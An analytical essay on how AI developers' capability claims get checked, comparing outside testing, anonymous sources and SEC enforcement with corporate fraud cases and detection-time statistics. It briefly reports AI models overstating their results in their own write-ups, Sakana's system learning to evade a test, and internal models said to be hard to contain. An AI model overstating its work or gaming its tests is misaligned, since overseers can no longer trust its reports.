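Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Epoch could see this because it had the experiments as well as the reports. A developer that lets AI run its research and reads only the summaries could unintentionally exaggerate its progress, much as Sakana did when it trusted a test that its own system had learned to evade.

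Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. The human method was already in their training data, so some of their improvement may have come from memorization. This problem will recur, because a published method is a fair test only for models whose training data predate it.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested AI agents on two research questions that nobody had published. The agents did all the engineering, but the people who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions is a very small sample, and researchers may be hard to please when a machine attempts their own project. In November, Epoch graded six recent models by hand on tasks from its everyday work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

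Together these tests are good evidence against a claim that a public model can do AI research by itself, but much weaker evidence about a laboratory's own figures. The laboratory may have better unreleased models, and it can spend far more on experiments. Above all, its staff work alongside the AI, and a model that cannot invent a training method may still save them weeks of programming.

Consider Anthropic's statements that its engineers ship eight times as much code as before and that its research is not yet moving twice as fast. Suppose programming once took up 30% of a project and AI now does that part eight times as fast:

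- New duration: 70% + 30% ÷ 8 = 73.75% of the old one
- Overall speed: 1 ÷ 0.7375 ≈ 1.36 times

The research moves about 36% faster, which fits both statements. An outsider can use this kind of calculation to check whether a company's figures are consistent with one another. But the 30% here is invented, and the real share is in the company's records. If Anthropic had written that its research was moving five times as fast, no test of its public models could have disproved that claim.

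An evaluator with access to those records could go further, as METR did when OpenAI invited it to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. But the company decides whether to invite an evaluator and how much to show it.

### What anonymous sources can establish

Reporters can sometimes learn what outside testers cannot. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 24, 2026), Axios reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. According to the article, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests.

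Employees are the best source on what employees fear, and if enough of them say the same thing, anonymity hardly weakens the report. The claim that the models are "far more powerful" is harder to check because it omits what they are better at, by how much and who measured it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic replied with a figure that outsiders could test. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

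A company's later actions can support part of such a story. On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The pause fits the report that staff had doubts about releasing them, but it does not show how capable the models are.

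Several sources who agree are convincing only if they learned the fact separately. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each source is right 80% of the time. If three independent sources confirm it, the probability that it is true rises to about 98%:

- 0.8³ ÷ (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 0.512 ÷ 0.520 ≈ 0.98

If all three heard it from the same colleague, they count as one source, and the probability is only 80%. Readers usually cannot tell which situation they are in. The risk of counting one source three times is high at a laboratory where a few people run the decisive tests and everybody else hears about the results.

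Anonymous sources are also more reliable on events than on quantities. The Information's two sources could credibly say that people in the Philippines were entering orders, because anyone who had watched the work would know. But a claim that a new model doubles the pace of research depends on definitions and on calculations that most employees have never checked. A reporter would need the underlying records and an outside specialist to read them before printing that claim as fact. The *Journal* had both for its reporting on Theranos's emails and dilution methods.

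### Access, licensing deals and chosen leaks

Reporters who cover AI depend on the companies for interviews, early access to new models and advance notice of announcements, all of which a company can withdraw without explanation. Specialist reporters, who are the most capable of judging a technical claim, therefore have the most to lose by disputing one. Sources may also be harder to find at OpenAI since it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

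Some publishers also have direct financial ties to the companies. News Corp, which owns the *Journal*, licenses its articles to OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to help pay for four new local newsrooms at Axios. *The New York Times* has the opposite conflict, since it sued OpenAI in 2023 over the use of its articles. These conflicts don't prove that any particular story is wrong, and Axios published an unflattering report about OpenAI despite the funding. If such deals kept editors from starting some investigations, that effect would be the hardest to detect.

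Companies can also choose what to leak. A rumour that a laboratory has an impressive unreleased model may help it attract investors and staff. An executive who made a false claim in a prospectus would have to defend it in court, but if the executive made it anonymously to a reporter, investors who relied on the article would struggle to prove who had misled them. Even a leak that a model is too dangerous to release can help the company, because it implies that the model is highly capable.

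A leak therefore deserves more weight if it harms the company's interests or includes something checkable. If a log recorded the model, task, date and score, outsiders could repeat the test once the model became public. According to Axios, however, staff at the two companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies do so, the people who corrected Sakana, Meta and OpenAI within days will be unable to check claims about the most advanced models.

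## How long each channel takes

Outsiders found the fault in Sakana's speed-ups within four days, but nearly six years passed before the public learned that Ranbaxy had falsified drug data. For each main case, the table shows how long the falsehood stayed hidden, how long the detector investigated before publishing, and how long confirmation then took. An asterisk marks a figure that depends on a judgement about when the false claim began.

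| Case and channel | False claim to exposure | Hidden time | Investigation time | Confirmation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikola (press, then short seller) | December 2016 to June 2020 | 42 months* | 12 weeks (Hindenburg) | 4 days (company's admission), 15 months (SEC) |
| Theranos (press) | Late 2013 to October 2015 | About 2 years* | 10 months | 3 months (laboratory inspectors), 29 months (SEC) |
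| Ranbaxy (whistleblower) | April 2003 to 2009 | Nearly 6 years* | More than 4 years | About 4 years |
| Cassava (short sellers) | September 2020 to August 2021 | 11 months* | Unknown | 37 months (SEC) |
| Nate (press) | Spring 2019 to mid-2022 | About 3 years* | Unknown | None yet; charges after 34 months |
| Builder.ai's technology (press) | Unknown to August 2019 | Unknown | Unknown | None after 7 years |
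| Sakana (outside testers) | February 20 to 24, 2025 | At most 4 days | At most 4 days | Within the same 4 days |
| Erdős claim (outside expert) | October 2025 | About 1 day | Less than 1 day | No official finding; OpenAI's Kevin Weil deleted the post |

The measured time to detection can change severalfold depending on the starting date. Nikola's overstatement went undetected for 42 months counting from Trevor Milton's unveiling of the truck, but for only seven counting from November 2019, when prosecutors said the fraud began. For Theranos, using the prosecutors' date lengthens the time from two years to about five.

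Most of the delay at Nikola came before anyone was investigating. The video of the rolling truck had been online for 29 months when Hindenburg started work, and Hindenburg then needed only 12 weeks. At Ranbaxy, Dinesh Thakur found the false data about 16 months after the earliest claims in the civil case, but the public did not hear of it for more than four years after that. An insider also reported Theranos to New York State 19 months before *The Wall Street Journal* published its article. Employees may be the first to know, but if they report to an authority instead of a journalist, it can take much longer for the public to find out.

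### How long frauds last in larger samples

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, regularly surveys its members about frauds they have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from January 2024 to September 2025. The median fraud lasted 12 months before someone detected it, down from 18 months in the 2016 edition. A third came to light within six months, and 5% lasted more than five years. The median depended on how the fraud came to light:

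- Surveillance or monitoring: 6 months
- Automated checks of transactions: 7 months
- Reconciling accounts: 8 months
- Tips, internal audits and management reviews: 12 months
- External audits: 18 months
- Notification by the police: 24 months

Most of these figures are a poor guide to research claims. ACFE defines occupational fraud as enriching oneself by deliberately misusing an employer's resources, so the employer is the victim. In 90% of the cases, someone stole or misused the employer's assets. An overstated technology usually benefits the employer, at least for a while, and managers have little reason to check their own conduct for it. False financial statements and frauds by owners and executives are better comparisons. The former lasted a median of 24 months and the latter 23 months, compared with 8 months for frauds by ordinary employees. Detection also means only that somebody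 noticed the fraud, and the media learned of 1% of the cases.

Black, Nilsson and colleagues (2018), in *Information Production, Misconduct Effort, and the Duration of Financial Misrepresentation*, studied 191 fraud cases that the SEC pursued. They measured the misstatement period, the run of quarters for which a company published false accounts. It averaged 7.5 quarters, or just under two years, with a median of six and a maximum of 31. A fraud can stay hidden for longer than this, because a company can stop publishing false figures before anyone exposes the old ones.

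The study also shows how much a scheduled check can help. For a fraud in its sixth quarter, the researchers estimated the chance that it would end in that quarter:

- 11.7% in an ordinary quarter
- 17.2% in the last quarter of the financial year, which auditors examine
- 38.4% in the last quarter if the auditor added an explanatory note to the report

If those rates held for a whole year, 61% of frauds would still be undetected after four ordinary quarters. That share would fall to 57% with an audit in the fourth quarter, and to 42% with an audit and a note. Managers seem to plan around the audit, since frauds that began in the first quarter of the financial year, when the next audit was furthest away, lasted more than five quarters longer than the others. Research claims have no annual audit, so a false one could well go undetected for longer than false accounts do.

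### How long the SEC takes

Karpoff and colleagues measured how long official confirmation took in 939 cases of false accounts. The SEC published its first accounting-enforcement release a median of 991 days (about 33 months) after the public first learned of the misconduct. The SEC cases against Nikola, Theranos and Cassava took 15, 29 and 37 months. Shareholders' lawyers filed their first suit after a median of 23 days, but filing a suit does not confirm misconduct.

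In one case, *The New York Times* exposed false accounting at Computer Associates, a software company, in April 2001. The SEC issued its first accounting-enforcement release 998 days later, and new information about the fraud and its consequences was still emerging in October 2010.

In fiscal 2020, the SEC took a median of 21.6 months from opening an investigation to filing a case, according to SEC figures cited in Zuckerman Law's *SEC Whistleblower Program*. Complex financial fraud cases and cases about what companies tell investors took an average of 34 months. A case about overstated research would normally belong to this group.

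Official confirmation has also become rarer. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Enforcement of Public Companies and Subsidiaries in FY 2025* (2025) counted only three new SEC actions against listed companies and their subsidiaries in the second half of fiscal 2025, when the previous low for a second half was 19. Brattle's *First Half of FY26 SEC Enforcement Activity* (2026) counted 92 SEC actions of all kinds in the following six months, 59% below the average for the same months of earlier years. The SEC, quoted in Patterson Belknap's *SEC Enforcement Results for FY 2025*, says it has refocused on fraud and that such cases often take two years or more. If so, some cases may still be coming. For now, the lack of an SEC case is even weaker evidence than before that a company told the truth.

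Whistleblowers wait longer still for their money. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, the SEC (2024) set out the steps:

1. The SEC wins a case large enough for an award and posts a notice on its website.
2. Whistleblowers have 90 days to apply for an award.
3. Staff check what each applicant contributed and make a preliminary decision, which the applicant can contest.
4. The commissioners have 30 days to ask for a review before the decision becomes final.

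The steps with no deadline take up most of the time. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Whistleblower Program Improved With More Work Ahead, IG Says* (2022) reported that whistleblowers waited more than a year on average for a decision after the SEC had used their information, down from nearly four years before late 2019. The wait may have grown since then, because final decisions fell from 315 in fiscal 2021 to 214 in fiscal 2023 while new notices rose from 148 to 201.

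Adding one year to the 34 months for a complex case gives almost four years from the start of an investigation to an award. This total is rough because the two figures come from different years. An engineer at an AI developer who loses a job over a tip would need another source of income in the meantime.

### Why the averages are too low

All these averages leave out frauds that nobody has found, because a fraud that is still hidden has no end date. Suppose three frauds came to light after one, two and three years:

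- (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 3 = 2 years

Now add six frauds that are still hidden after five years. Counting each of them as five years, the least it can be, gives:

- (1 + 2 + 3 + 6 × 5) ÷ 9 = 4 years

The true average of the nine is therefore at least four years, twice the figure for the exposed cases alone. The median rises more, from two years to at least five. If the six unexposed frauds all came out after ten years, the average would be 7.3 years, and if they never came out, there would be no meaningful average. The assumption that three of the nine frauds are exposed matches the estimate by Dyck and colleagues that about a third of corporate frauds come to light.

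Medical researchers have a similar problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they have good methods for including those patients. But they know how many patients they enrolled, whereas nobody has a list of hidden frauds. Black and colleagues left out cases that began after 2006 because some might not have come to light by 2012, when their data ended. This made the newest cases more comparable with the older ones, but the sample still lacked frauds that the SEC never found.

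The problem is worse for AI because most of the claims are recent. A false claim made in January 2025 and exposed by December 2026 was hidden for at most 23 months. Some corrections did take only days, but any false claim from that January that will take five years to expose is not yet in the record.

### Which delays could be shorter

Finding a source can take years because the source has to decide to speak. Investment Executive describes a whistleblower who reported conduct to the SEC four years after first seeing it and 17 months after realising it might be illegal. The SEC cut the award for the delay, as it did with eight awards in fiscal 2025. Clear reporting routes may shorten the delay. In ACFE's survey, the median fraud lasted 11 months at organisations with a formal way to report it and 17 months at the others, although organisations with such systems may also be better run in other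 ways.

Legal review adds less time if it goes on alongside the reporting, as it did at the *Journal* for the Theranos article.

Official confirmation could also be faster. After formally warning someone of likely charges, SEC staff have 180 days under the U.S. Code to file a case or notify their director. But this deadline applies only to the last stage of an investigation, and staff can meet it without filing a case. Better sorting of tips might save more time, since two people sent about 12,000 of the roughly 27,000 tips that the SEC received in fiscal 2025.

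Other delays are unavoidable because establishing the truth takes time. Finding out whether Cassava's drug helped patients required giving it to them and waiting. A forecast about 2028 cannot be proved wrong before then. Sakana admitted its error within four days but took seven months to publish corrected figures, because it had to build a better test and run the system again. A newspaper could publish sooner if it skipped the second source or the company's chance to reply, but it would then print more false accusations.

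### When the technology changes first

AI can change a great deal during an investigation. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of it and the leading AI models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz quotes both scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

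Suppose a developer had falsely claimed in March 2026 that its unreleased model could solve the whole test. A newspaper that started work at once and took ten months, as the *Journal* did with Theranos, would publish in January 2027, two months after another company's model had reached 100%. An SEC case that took 34 months would arrive in January 2029, when any good model could do what the developer had lied about.

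The March claim would still have been false despite the later success, and anti-fraud law judges a statement by the facts at the time. But if the developer's own model had caught up with the claim before the exposure, its share price might barely fall, and investors would struggle to prove a loss. The money raised on the false claim might have paid for the work that made it true. Those most clearly harmed would be rivals who had published honest scores and lost investors or staff to the developer's false claim, and they would find it hard to prove the size of their losses.

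Something similar has already happened with technologies that advance more slowly. Nikola had working prototypes of a newer truck 14 months before Bloomberg reported that its first truck had never worked. Builder.ai announced a working AI code generator more than four years after the *Wall Street Journal* questioned its claims.

Whether an exposure comes too late depends on the decision. Suppose a customer signs a contract two months after a false claim about an AI model, investors buy shares after six months, and a new model replaces the old one after eight. If detectors start work on the day of the claim and take as long as they did in the earlier cases, the results are:

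- Outside testers (4 days) warn everyone in time.
- A short seller (12 weeks) is too late for the customer but in time for the investors.
- A newspaper (10 months) publishes after the new model has replaced the old one.

Even a timely exposure may not change the decision. Nate's founder allegedly went on deceiving investors for about six months after the first article. An exposure that comes too late for the decision can still help people decide whether to believe the same managers next time.

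The law sets a deadline of its own. The SEC has five years to seek a civil penalty, and the period runs from the violation, not from its discovery, as Velikonja (2020), in *Public Enforcement After Kokesh*, explains. A claim that stayed hidden for 42 months, like Nikola's, and then took the median 33 months to confirm would miss the deadline by more than a year:

- 42 + 33 = 75 months, compared with a limit of 60

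A company that keeps repeating a false claim commits new violations, each with its own five-year limit on penalties. But if the company made the claim once, raised money and moved on to its next model, the SEC might be too late to collect a penalty, and the whistleblower might get no award.
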